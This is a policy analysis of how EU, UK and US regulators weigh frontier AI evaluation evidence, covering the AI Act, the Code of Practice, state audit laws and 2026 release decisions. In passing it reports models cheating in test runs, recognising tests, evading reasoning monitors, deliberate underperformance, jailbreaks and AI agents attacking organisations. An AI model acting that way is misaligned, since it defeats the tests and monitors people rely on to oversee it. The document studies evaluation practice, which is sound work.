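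The report must also explain which statistic the threshold applies to. In one of STREAM's invented examples, a score below 60% rules out a dangerous ability. In another, a model averages 47.3%, but its best run reaches 68.8%, and its average rises to 63.7% when it has extra tools and the best of five answers is counted. If the 60% threshold applied to that model, the 47.3% average would fall below it and the other two scores would not. The right statistic depends on what the attacker can do. A model that succeeds in 30% of attempts will succeed at least once in five about 83% of the time, so officials should worry more about a criminal who can try five times than the 30% suggests.

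### What can stay secret

Public reports should leave out working exploits and jailbreaks, which help attackers, and protocols for handling pathogens, which may help them more. They should also leave out test questions, because published questions end up in the next model's training data. There is much less reason to withhold counts, intervals, model versions and thresholds. An agency could reasonably delay publishing a few figures, because a foreign spy service might use even a success rate to decide which model to steal, but that risk is a weak reason to withhold them all.

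McCaslin and colleagues propose that a developer leave sensitive details out of its report, show them to an independent third party such as an AI security institute, and include that party's statement in the report. They also show how to publish part of a question. In their example, they black out the pathogen's name and the protocol's steps, but the reader still learns how hard the question is compared with the rest.

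A government evaluator can't be the independent reviewer of its own secret test, but another country's institute could. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) shows that two institutes can work on one model within days of its launch. Some US benchmarks are classified, and their reviewers would need a security clearance. The reviewer's statement should list what they saw and which numbers they recalculated, because "we reviewed the evaluation" could mean they only read the slides.

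Evaluators can also prove that they didn't change a secret test after seeing the results. Before the first run, they put the tasks, the scoring rule and the threshold in a file, add a long random number so that nobody can guess the contents, and publish the file's cryptographic hash, a short string that anyone with the file can recompute. Making a different file with the same hash is practically impossible, so a cleared reviewer can later check the file against the published hash.

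Evaluators can also check their set-up by rerunning public tests. CAISI reran one public science benchmark on V4 Pro and got the same score DeepSeek had reported, so a faulty set-up is a less likely reason for the model's low scores on CAISI's private tests. NIST has also started a programme that scores models on test data their developers haven't seen, beginning with models that handle images as well as text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Keeping the test data from developers is useful there, and it doesn't require keeping the method or the scores secret.

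None of these checks shows whether the secret tasks resemble the danger. Outsiders need to see some of the tasks to judge that. Saturated tasks are good candidates for publication because they no longer separate the best models. An evaluator could publish the ones that wouldn't help an attacker, so that experts can judge what kind of test the evaluator builds.

Evaluators should also publish a list of every evaluation they complete, with the model and the date, even when the result stays secret. Without it, readers can't tell whether the published results are typical or hand-picked.

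## Where the law says which evaluations count: the European Union and US states

AISI and CAISI largely choose how much of their evaluations to report. EU law is more prescriptive. The AI Act lets the European Commission test a model itself, and a Code of Practice sets out the tests that developers should run or commission before a release. US state laws mostly cover what developers disclose and who checks their work.

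### When the Commission may test a model

The European Commission's AI Office must request documents under *Article 91* before it tests a model for compliance under Article 92. It can skip that step if it is investigating a systemic risk (broadly, a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models). Article 92 mentions an alert from the AI Act's scientific panel as a typical reason to investigate, but the AI Office can act without one. Whether it is checking compliance or investigating a risk, it must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

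The European Commission may appoint outside experts to do the testing. Under Article 68, they must have expertise in AI and be independent of every AI provider. Under the procedural regulation it adopted in July, the Commission must also consider any contract an expert has had with any provider in at least the previous 12 months. The Commission normally finds experts through an open call, but it can appoint members of the scientific panel directly. A company can object to an expert, with reasons, but cannot veto the appointment.

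The regulation also addresses several problems that voluntary testers have had. The Commission can set minimum speeds for its access to the model, so that a slow connection doesn't use up testing time. It can also require the provider to turn off logging of the tests, so that the provider doesn't learn what the Commission is looking for. The provider must ensure that no technical constraint seriously impedes the evaluation. A configuration fault like the one that stopped AISI from checking GPT-5.5's final safeguards would arguably breach that duty.

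But the regulation sets no standard for the quality of the test. The Commission could base its case on ten attempts against one undefended network, and the regulation would not exclude that evidence.

### From a test result to an order

The evidence the Commission needs depends on what it wants to do. The table combines the July regulation with the European Commission's *Article 93*, on measures, and *Article 101*, on fines.

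| Action | What the Commission needs |
|---|---|
| Urgent interim measure, such as keeping a model off the market | A risk of serious damage and a prima facie finding that the provider broke the Act |
| Request to reduce a systemic risk | An evaluation that raised "serious and substantiated concern" |
| Request to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | The measure must be "necessary and appropriate" |
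| Fine | A finding that the provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently |

A "serious and substantiated concern" presumably requires less than proof. An official who puts the chance of a catastrophic capability at 28% after a good test could reasonably have such a concern. The word "substantiated" suggests that it isn't enough for the Commission to be unable to rule the capability out, but no court has yet had to decide this.

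Oddly, Article 93 requires an evaluation before a request to reduce a risk but not before a recall, which is more drastic. A court would probably still expect strong evidence for a recall, because without it the recall would be hard to defend as necessary.

The Commission can fine a provider that ignores a request under Article 93 to take these measures. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Refusing access for an evaluation carries the same maximum.

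Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply. The reply can be 50 pages long, plus annexes of evidence, and the company's outside technical experts can normally read the unredacted file. The company could use the reply to argue that the testers ran too few attempts or mistook a shortcut for a real success. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The EU therefore treats the quality of the Commission's own tests as a question of how much weight they deserve, which the parties argue about afterwards.

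The Act has no equivalent exchange for a request to restrict a model. The AI Office can choose to hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider first, in which the provider can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding.

### What the Commission has done so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month of gaining its powers. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. According to Mondaq, one set of requests covered safety, security, independent external evaluations and the monitoring of models after release.

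In October, after AI agents had attacked Hugging Face and other organisations, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, and other news outlets repeated the report. But a month later the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, still described an investigation as a possible step after requests for information. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the AI Office had just sent the two companies more questions, including how many incidents had occurred and which were in Europe. Virkkunen said the companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press.

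All of these steps are requests for information, not evaluations under Article 92, so there is no example yet of a test the Commission would consider good enough.

It is also uncertain whether the Act covers a model still in testing. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers contest the Act's reach. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, some legal experts think it applies only to models already on the market. A Commission official replied that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply if a model left its test environment and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

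This could prevent the Commission from testing a model when the result would be most useful for a release decision. The Commission's interim power to keep a model off the market suggests that it expects to act before some launches, but it can use that power only after finding signs of an infringement. For most new models, then, the evidence before release will have to come from tests that the developer arranges.

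### The tests that developers arrange

The Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the Act. Independent experts appointed by the European Commission led the drafting. The Code's Safety and Security chapter applies to the most advanced general-purpose models. The drafters assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which reproduces the text. Punto Informatico reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the Code. A company that doesn't sign must show by other means that it complies with the Act, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

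A signatory must complete a full risk assessment before it puts a model on the market, and may go ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable. It then explains this judgement to the AI Office in a Model Report. The report is normally due by launch, but the signatory may send it up to 15 business days later if it is acting in good faith and sends a shorter report first. The AI Office may therefore not see the full test results until three weeks after launch.

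Appendix 3 of the chapter sets out what the evaluations must be like:

- Scientific rigour: Every evaluation needs internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. The suggested ways to show internal validity include large enough samples, repeated runs under different conditions and detailed inspection of what the model did.
- Elicitation: Testers must get at least as much out of the model as the relevant attackers could, and give it tools like those it is likely to have in use. They must also minimise the risk that the model deliberately underperforms.
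- Safeguard tests: The more a decision to release depends on safeguards, the more thoroughly the developer must test them, including against jailbreaks.
- Teams and resources: Testers need expertise in both evaluation and the risk in question, as well as enough access, information, time, staff and computing power. Access may include the model's written reasoning and a version with the fewest safeguards.
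- External evaluators: Qualified outsiders must also evaluate the model, unless one of two exceptions applies.

An outside evaluator must be independent of the developer in its finances, operations and management, and free to reach its own conclusions. It also needs expertise in the risk, experience evaluating models and good information security. The developer may not store or analyse the evaluator's test inputs and outputs without permission.

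A developer doesn't need external evaluators if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one that counts as a safe reference. The developer must expect no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, and the new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. A new frontier model should rarely qualify, because its developer usually advertises higher scores. But saturated benchmarks won't show an improvement, so a more capable model could still meet the condition on scores.

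The other exception applies if the developer searches early and still can't appoint a qualified evaluator. The suggested search is a public call that stays open for 20 business days. The developer can then release the model without an outside evaluation, but must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Virkkunen told reporters that using external experts was an obligation for very capable models, but signatories have that obligation only if neither exception applies.

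### Conditions that decide and conditions that add weight

The Code's wording shows which requirements are firm, although it doesn't use the terms admissibility and weight. In the table, a condition "decides" if an evaluation must meet it to fulfil the developer's commitment to evaluate the model.

| Condition | Effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Internal validity, external validity and reproducibility | Decides | The developer must ensure all three, though the ways of showing them are only suggestions |
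| Elicitation that matches attackers and expected use | Decides | The Code makes both a minimum |
| Safeguard tests under attack | Decides if the release depends on safeguards | How deep they go varies with how much depends on them |
| External evaluator's independence, expertise and security | Decides whether the test counts as external | The Code lists them as requirements |
| A PhD, a published test method or three years' experience | Adds weight | These only indicate expertise |
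| At least 20 business days for testing | Adds weight | The Code gives this as an example of enough time |
| Lack of an external evaluator after a proper search | Reduces weight | The developer can proceed with more caution |

The European example of 20 business days is a useful yardstick, though not a minimum. SecureBio's eight days with GPT-5.5 included only six weekdays. The 30-day maximum in the American voluntary framework includes at least 20 weekdays, so a developer that used all 30 days would meet the European example.

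The Code doesn't require the AI Office to ignore an evaluation that fails a deciding condition, and the developer may still have to act on it. During development, signatories also run "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated tests, which don't have to meet Appendix 3. If the results are worrying, the developer must investigate further. The developer still needs the full set of evaluations to justify a release.

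The Code's reporting rules give the AI Office limited means of checking a test. The Model Report must describe how the developer ran and scored each relevant evaluation, and include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. Five are too few to catch much cheating. GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of AISI's runs, and at that rate five random transcripts would include no attempt about 47% of the time. The developer must also supply any transcripts that materially affect the understanding of a risk, but it can supply only those it has found. The AI Office can ask for a larger sample, and probably should for cyber tests.

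### Realism and defenders

The Code deals with realism through external validity, which it defines as being suitably calibrated for the results to be used as a proxy for the model's behaviour outside the test. A developer may show this by documenting the test environment and how it differs from the real world. AISI did roughly this in April when it wrote that its ranges had no defenders.

As with the STREAM checklist, though, a test can be fully documented and still be unrealistic. The Code requires signatories to assess the risk of large-scale, sophisticated cyber-attacks, including attacks on critical systems, but AISI's April ranges would be a poor proxy for a power grid with its own security team.

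The Code doesn't require active defenders in any test. It lists the offence-defence balance as a possible source of risk, and its elicitation rules require testers to match the attacker, but no rule requires them to match the defender. The Code does require defenders for signatories' own security. To protect their models from theft, signatories must have detection software on all their networks and devices and a security team to respond to its alerts.

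This omission may do little harm when a model fails on an undefended network, because that failure is already good evidence of safety. It becomes a problem if the model succeeds and the developer argues that real security teams would stop it. The case for release then depends on those teams, but the Code's rule on testing safeguards covers only the developer's own safeguards. The AI Office could still object, with good reason, that the developer hasn't shown external validity.

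### Whether a British or American result would count

A developer could probably use an AISI evaluation as its external evaluation under the Code. AISI has the expertise, and no developer owns or manages it. It depends on developers for access, but so does almost every outside evaluator, and the Code makes developers responsible for providing it. CAISI could probably qualify for the same reasons.

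The evaluation would still have to meet the rest of Appendix 3. If AISI had only a few days, or tested an early checkpoint with different safeguards, the developer would have to explain why the result was good enough for the model it released. A developer that lost access to AISI because of a White House request could not skip external testing for that reason alone, because it could still look for other evaluators.

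The developer first chooses the evaluator, explains the choice in the Model Report and includes any available report from the evaluator, as far as confidentiality allows. The AI Office then reviews this material and can ask for more information. The Code has no list of approved foreign institutes and no procedure for recognising one in advance. If a dispute ended in a fine, the Court of Justice could make the final ruling.

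American results raise a further problem, because a developer may redact parts of the Model Report if national security laws require it. In the worst case, the AI Office could learn that CAISI had tested a model but not what CAISI had found. If a developer relied on such a test, the AI Office should give it very little weight because it could not read the results.

A government's opinion can also influence a release without counting as an external evaluation. Signatories must describe whether and how input from governments affects their decisions to proceed. If the US government asked a developer to limit a launch, as it did with GPT-5.6, the developer would have to disclose whether the request had affected its decision, even if the request came without test results.

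The Commission would apply a stricter test of independence if it wanted to appoint AISI or CAISI as its own expert under Article 92, because the Act's test covers every AI provider, while the Code's covers only the developer whose model is being evaluated. CAISI works through agreements with several developers, which the Commission would have to consider, although they wouldn't automatically disqualify it. The Commission could therefore reject an institute that a developer could accept under the Code.

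### The American state laws

The US state measures leave much more open about which evaluations count. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, mainly requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Publishing the plans lets readers see what a developer promised to test, but it doesn't improve the tests.

Illinois goes further in SB 315, which requires annual independent audits from 2028. How much these audits reveal about the quality of a developer's evaluations will depend on what the auditor examines. An auditor who reruns a sample of tests might discover that the developer used a weak scaffold, but one who only checks whether the developer followed its own published plan would pass a company that carried out a poor test as planned.

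An annual audit is also of limited use for release decisions because of its timing. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra between February and November 2026, so a yearly audit would have come after several of those launches. It could still improve later decisions, for instance by showing that the company regularly tested checkpoints weaker than the models it shipped.

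California's SB 813 and AB 1405 focus on the auditor and include an auditor registry. A registry can help developers find an evaluator and let the public see who is doing the work. It doesn't specify how many attempts the auditor should make or whether the test needs defenders.

| Measure | Main subject | What it leaves open for a release decision |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | The evidence and the evaluator | How much is "adequate" or "appropriate" |
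| Illinois SB 315 | Regular checks by an independent auditor | Whether a particular model's tests were good enough before launch |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | The auditor | How to run and judge a test |
| New York RAISE Act | Disclosure | Whether the disclosed tests support the claim |

An official could combine the US state measures, for example by using a published safety plan to see what the developer intended and an audit to see whether the developer followed the plan. But neither a published plan nor an auditor's registration is evidence that a model is safe, so the official still needs the test results. Federal agencies have arrangements for obtaining those results that don't depend on the state measures.

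### Too vague to enforce, or too quick to age

One criticism of the European rules is that a regulator can't easily enforce words like "adequate" and "appropriate". The Code defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, which doesn't help much in a dispute. It defines "best practice" as what the providers of the most advanced models accept as best, so the companies partly set their own standard. The "state of the art" must go beyond best practice, but the Code doesn't specify by how much.

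Suppose a developer tests a model ten times on a cyber range, and the model fails every time. The developer concludes that the model can't carry out such attacks, but ten failures are compatible with a success rate as high as 26%. The Code lists "large enough sample sizes" only as one possible way to show internal validity, so the developer could argue that ten long attempts were appropriate. The AI Office could disagree, but it would have to work out and defend its own minimum sample size. A rule requiring 59 straight failures for a claim that the success rate is below 5% would leave much less room for dispute.

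Enforcement is even harder because the Commission fines companies for breaking the Act, and a breach of the voluntary Code isn't automatically a breach of the Act. A signatory's commitments affect the size of a fine, but the Commission must first show that the company broke the Act.

The drafters reply that the science changes too fast for fixed tests. They call evaluation an "evolving challenge" and ask readers to interpret the Code's terms in light of their purpose, so that the terms remain useful as models improve. The history of AISI's tests supports this. Models saturated AISI's six longest cyber tasks by May 2026, then beat Zero Energy in a year when AISI had expected it to remain unbeaten. If the drafters had written the best cyber test of 2025 into the Code, a developer could now satisfy the rule with a test that no longer distinguishes between dangerous models.

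Regular updates would reduce the problem but not remove it. The drafters suggested a review about every two years, with emergency changes in rare cases and continuous guidance from the AI Office in between. At AISI's estimated doubling times of 8 and 4.7 months, the length of cyber tasks that models can complete would grow 8- to 34-fold in two years, so a named test could easily become useless well before its next review.

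The argument that detailed rules become outdated is strong for the content of tests but much weaker for how developers run and report them. Regulators don't need to predict the next model to make developers report the number of attempts, the exact checkpoint or whether defenders were present. The Code already includes some figures of this kind, such as the five random samples and the 15-business-day limit on late reports, and they won't become outdated just because models improve.

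Even the vague terms are better than no rule. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* points out that some companies had published no safety framework, and that many documents accompanying new models left out safety evaluations. A company that has promised "adequate" testing must at least explain what it did and why it was enough.

The AI Office can also make the terms more precise without changing the Code, by publishing guidance and through a taskforce of signatories that it chairs. The European Commission says the taskforce is meant to make the Code's application coherent. But the office needs staff who can tell good elicitation from bad. The drafters wanted about 200 people to implement the Act, including 100 in the office's safety unit, and warned that nobody there had the job of following developments at the frontier. The office has more than 125 staff in total,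 still well short of 200, and it will often have to challenge the judgement of companies that know their models much better than it does.

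## How the United States and the United Kingdom decided in 2026

In 2026, US and UK officials relied on voluntary agreements, a framework that only a few companies have seen and, in one case, export controls. They had no equivalent of the EU's Code of Practice to apply. No published part of the US and UK arrangements specifies how much evidence is enough to release a model or to hold it back.

### The arrangements in place by November

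The American evaluator, CAISI, has had testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI since 2024. On 5 May 2026 it announced three more, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios reported in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* that the terms of the two older agreements had been updated. CAISI may test the five companies' models before and after release, including in classified facilities, and experts from other agencies may take part. NIST says the agreements aim to share information and encourage voluntary product improvements, so a developer can still release a model after a bad result.

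President Trump signed his executive order on 2 June. Its text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to set up two things:

- A classified benchmarking process, which measures how good models are at advanced hacking and sets a threshold for calling one a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, decides which models have reached it, after consulting other officials.
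- A voluntary framework, through which developers can ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who get it early.

The order gives nobody authority to create a mandatory licence or permit. The NSA's threshold determines which models the framework covers, not whether they are safe to release. It also concerns only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help a novice make a virus but was poor at hacking would fall below it. CAISI could still test that model for biological risks under its own agreements. In its summary, *Trump AI Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine expects assessments under the order to build on CAISI's work.

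The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, so the public launch may be later. A draft from May allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

Developers that decline face no penalty, but those that sell to the government may not feel entirely free to refuse. The lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues warn in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that developers that decline may be at a disadvantage when they seek government contracts or trusted partner status.

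### The unpublished framework

A White House official told Semafor that the agencies had finished the framework by the 1 August deadline (*White House silent on public release of its AI framework*). On 4 August, officials went through it with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies, but they had no plans to publish it (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). The companies could not photograph the document. Axios' *Scoop* (9 September 2026) reported that some of them were working largely from memory.

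What outsiders know of its contents comes mostly from people who attended the briefings. In an earlier report, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August, they described these terms:

- A covered model is closed, meaning that its developer hasn't published the weights. It also has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks, but the framework doesn't clearly define either condition.
- During the review, the developer keeps the model in a high-security environment, limits its own employees' access and logs everyone who uses it.
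- Officials from several parts of the administration take part in the review, with no single office in charge.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to their public form as possible, which should help avoid a mismatch like the one between Mythos Preview's checkpoints. This may conflict with the order's timetable, because a model that the government receives 30 days before even trusted partners do may still change a good deal before its public release.

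The framework's exclusion of open models is harder to justify on evidential grounds, because testing before release matters most when nobody can recall the weights afterwards. CAISI can still test open models in other ways, as it did with Kimi K3, but Moonshot AI was about to publish that model's weights anyway.

The vague definition also makes it hard to tell whether the government treats companies equally. One person familiar with the process told Axios in September that the definition amounted to telling developers "you know what I mean". The NSA's threshold may settle doubtful cases if it is precise, but it is classified.

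The White House's AI framework is apparently not public. A White House official accepted that it was unclassified but said "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported concern in the industry that companies that missed the briefing may stay out because they don't know what they would be agreeing to. In August it was also unclear whether any foreign government could count as a trusted partner, and Britain did not answer Axios' questions about this (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026).

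### Promises by the developers

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Courts can't enforce the accord. An auditor could check whether a company ran the tests it promised, but the published terms don't make a launch depend on the findings.

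Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company for a long period, instead of receiving a model shortly before its launch. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised them in September, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. On 19 November Zvi Mowshowitz referred to OpenAI's "new somewhat embedded evaluators", which suggests that OpenAI had started but hadn't gone as far as he would like. Embedded evaluators could track how a model changes between checkpoints and spend months on slow tests. They would still depend on the company for access, and the promise doesn't give them the power to stop a release.

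The UK's AISI can only advise. Levi and colleagues still consider British testing more institutionalised than the American framework. AISI's influence comes mainly from publishing its results, which the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) can then turn into advice for companies.

### Four decisions

The table compares four decisions from April to November. A test listed as missing may exist in secret, especially where the government decided.

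| Model | Who decided | Evidence known to the public | Missing or unpublished tests | Public explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | Anthropic | Company, METR and AISI tests | Success against active defenders | Statements by Anthropic, report by AISI |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | US government | A reported jailbreak of Fable 5 | Same attack on rival models; retest after repairs | National security cited; no reasons for lifting the order |
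| GPT-5.6, June to July | White House offices, with OpenAI complying | General concern about cyber risk | Cyber results against a stated threshold | Mostly press reports and a staff memo |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November | OpenAI | Company, SecureBio and AISI tests | Active defenders; government test of cyber safeguards | System card at launch, AISI report two weeks later |

### Mythos Preview: a restriction by the developer

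Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected partners because it thought no existing safeguards were good enough for a general release. The partner programme had already begun when AISI published its April report, so the public report cannot have been the reason for the restriction, though AISI may have shared results with Anthropic earlier.

AISI's result supports the restriction fairly well, even though the test had no active defenders, because a general release would have put weakly defended companies at risk. A test against a defended network could have strengthened the case for a wider release if the model had failed it, but Anthropic didn't need that test to justify caution.

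The safety of giving the model to the partners depended on whether they would use it responsibly and protect their accounts from thieves. A cyber range can't test either, so officials judging this half of the decision would have learned more from an audit of the partners' security than from ten more attempts at "The Last Ones".

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5: a suspension after a jailbreak

On 12 June the US government used export controls to order Anthropic to block foreign nationals' access to both models, and Anthropic took them offline for everyone. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the American think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) writes that the order was not based on any systematic evaluation and that nobody had determined that Fable 5 was riskier than other models. Another company, which Anthropic says was Amazon, had found a way past the model's safeguards and alerted officials who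 had taken no part in the earlier safety evaluations.

A jailbreak alone is weak evidence of whether one model's safeguards are worse than another's, because AISI's testers had eventually broken every system they had tried. To use invented figures, suppose skilled attackers find a jailbreak in 98% of models with unusually weak safeguards and 90% of the rest. An official who thought there was a 20% chance that Fable 5's safeguards were unusually weak should then raise that only to about 21% after hearing of the jailbreak. Officials would have learned more from how long the attack took, whether it worked on every kind of request and how soon Anthropic's monitoring would have caught a real user.

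Sexton asks whether officials would have reacted the same way to a jailbreak of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which he considers about as capable as Fable 5. It is a good question, because AISI had broken GPT-5.5's safeguards in six hours and the government had issued no such order. But the source he cites for this similarity compares the two models on coding. Fable 5 belonged to the same class as the Mythos models, and Epoch AI thought the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint was much stronger at hacking than GPT-5.5. If Fable 5 was also much stronger at hacking, the same weakness in its safeguards was more dangerous. The government could have defended the order on those grounds, and a side-by-side test of the two models would have shown whether that defence was sound.

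The order also fits the evidence poorly. A jailbreak is as useful to an American criminal as to a foreign one, but the order barred only foreign nationals. It also covered Mythos 5, which Anthropic had given to vetted organisations with some safeguards already lifted, so discovering a way past Fable 5's safeguards gave little new reason to withdraw Mythos 5. The government probably chose export controls simply because they were the quickest legal tool available.

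A temporary suspension can be reasonable on thin evidence if the possible harm is large and officials can reverse the decision quickly. Even then, the suspension itself does harm. Hashim reported in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* that a legal technology start-up, Legion, sued the government and called the harm to its business "existential". He also relayed a report that the NSA, whose analysts had been testing Mythos, lost access during the dispute.

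The government later lifted the restrictions, after first working with Anthropic to strengthen the models' security, according to Forlini. Sexton objects that the administration neither explained its decision nor described what had changed to make the model safe. To justify lifting the restrictions, officials would have needed a check that the original attack no longer worked and a new attempt to break the repaired safeguards. If they made that attempt, they could have published how many hours it lasted and whether it succeeded without helping an attacker.

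Without an explanation, it is harder to rule out that personal relations affected the outcome. While the ban was in force, Trump told Axios that he had seen Anthropic as a national security threat but had found Amodei "nice" and "smart" when they talked at the G7 summit. Anthropic had also sent another founder, Tom Brown, to White House meetings in Amodei's place after officials reportedly found Amodei too difficult. None of this proves that personalities decided anything, and officials may have had good technical reasons both times, but the public cannot check.

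### GPT-5.6: approval customer by customer

News outlets reported on 25 June that the White House had told OpenAI not to release GPT-5.6 to the public yet. According to Hashim, citing The Information, Altman told staff in a memo that the government would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period". He hoped for a general release a couple of weeks later. Two White House offices, the National Cyber Director's and the one that handles science and technology policy, reportedly made the decision because of the same kind of cyber risk that had worried them about Fable 5.

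A little over three weeks earlier, Trump had signed an order that disclaimed any mandatory approval of new models. The White House's request was technically compatible with that order because OpenAI agreed to it. But the government had just forced a competitor's models offline, which gave OpenAI a strong reason to agree. Hashim called the result a de facto licensing regime.

Officials published no test result for GPT-5.6 to justify the hold. They may have had classified evidence or results from CAISI. METR's public evaluation in June covered AI self-improvement, so the White House could not have used it to judge whether GPT-5.6's hacking ability was too dangerous.

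Officials approving customers would also have needed evidence about each customer, including how it checked its staff and whether it logged what they did. Officials could have limited approval to customers with a clear defensive use for the model. Without published criteria, a company that failed to get access couldn't know what to improve.

OpenAI made the model generally available on 9 July, about two weeks after the news of the hold. According to an Axios report that Hashim cites, the White House had wanted the delay partly to finish building its testing framework, but the release came more than three weeks before the framework was due. Officials either completed the tests that mattered early or stopped waiting for the framework. Releasing the model without waiting would be easier to defend if the preview had given officials reassuring evidence, such as little sign of misuse, but they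 did not publicly say that it had.

Altman said he had told the government that such ad hoc rules were "not our preferred long term model". He objected to the process, but OpenAI still complied.

The episode also weakens the charge that the government was simply punishing Anthropic, because it held back OpenAI's models two weeks after suspending Anthropic's. But OpenAI agreed to a short delay before launch, while Anthropic had to withdraw products customers were already using. Some of that difference comes from timing, since officials learned of Fable 5's jailbreak only after the model's release.

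### GPT-6.2 Astra: government results after the launch

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI had tested a pre-release version from 10 to 13 November. AISI did not publish its results until 1 December, but it finished testing four days before the launch, so OpenAI may already have known when it released the model that it had beaten the Zero Energy network in all twelve runs.

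Earlier publication of AISI's result would probably not have changed OpenAI's decision. On launch day, OpenAI already rated the model Critical for cybersecurity and High for biological and chemical risks, according to system card passages quoted in Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. It was also the first model OpenAI had released outside the company with a High rating for AI self-improvement. AISI's result supported the cyber rating but did not weaken the case for release, because OpenAI already accepted that the model was dangerous and relied on safeguards to release it.

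AISI ran Zero Energy with those safeguards off, so the result doesn't show whether they work. AISI also didn't measure how much the model could help a human attacker, as Help Net Security notes. That matters for a general release because a criminal with some hacking skill may get more from using the model as an assistant than from letting it attack a network alone. Four days was hardly enough to add these tests, because a typical successful run on Zero Energy took 15 hours and AISI also needed time to check what the model had done.

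OpenAI's own evidence on the safeguards was mixed. It reported applying its strongest safeguards yet, but it had found that the new models were less resistant to jailbreaks than before, and it had adjusted which high-risk requests they would refuse. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning, which makes good behaviour in a test less reassuring.

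The best example of testing that affected the product came from outside government. SecureBio received access on 26 October, more than three weeks before the launch. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant that rarely refused requests to help evade screening, such as the checks DNA suppliers run on orders to stop people buying dangerous sequences, when OpenAI's separate biological filters were off. SecureBio sent preliminary findings on 30 October, and OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every request on the task. With all the production safeguards on, every variant had refused throughout.

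The change therefore added a second layer of protection in case an attacker gets past the filters. The change was possible because SecureBio reported the problem 18 days before the launch. SecureBio also had time to examine the updated version before its final report on 13 November, which AISI could not do with GPT-5.5.

AISI's two-week delay mattered more to companies that might be attacked. After the results came out, the NCSC's Peter Haigh advised organisations to deal with vulnerabilities "within hours, not days" and to take old systems offline if they can't monitor them properly, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Companies could have used the two weeks to make these changes. But publishing on the new model's launch day would not have warned them before the capability became available, because GPT-6 Astra, which also beat Zero Energy, had been available since September.

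### Decisions without a standard of evidence

Sexton and Hashim both object that the American government made these decisions without a defined standard. Hashim was frustrated that officials had no benchmarks for what makes a model safe, but he still thought it good that they were acting at all. Sexton wants Congress to require a review before every frontier release and to block any model that fails. He worries that decisions now depend on a company's relationship with the White House. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by Forlini, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

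The main argument for leaving officials free to decide is that they can act quickly. Developers launch new models every few months, while Sexton concedes that agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration can take years to act. Officials should not have to finish a year-long study before responding to an attack already under way. Benchmarks also might not have predicted the reported jailbreak of Fable 5, so a government that could act only on a fixed list of test scores might have had to ignore it.

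This is a good argument for letting officials suspend a model before they have full evidence. It is a much weaker argument for having no standard, because officials can write one before an emergency and then apply it quickly. They can also explain a decision after the danger has passed, and the government no longer had to act within hours when it lifted the order against Anthropic.

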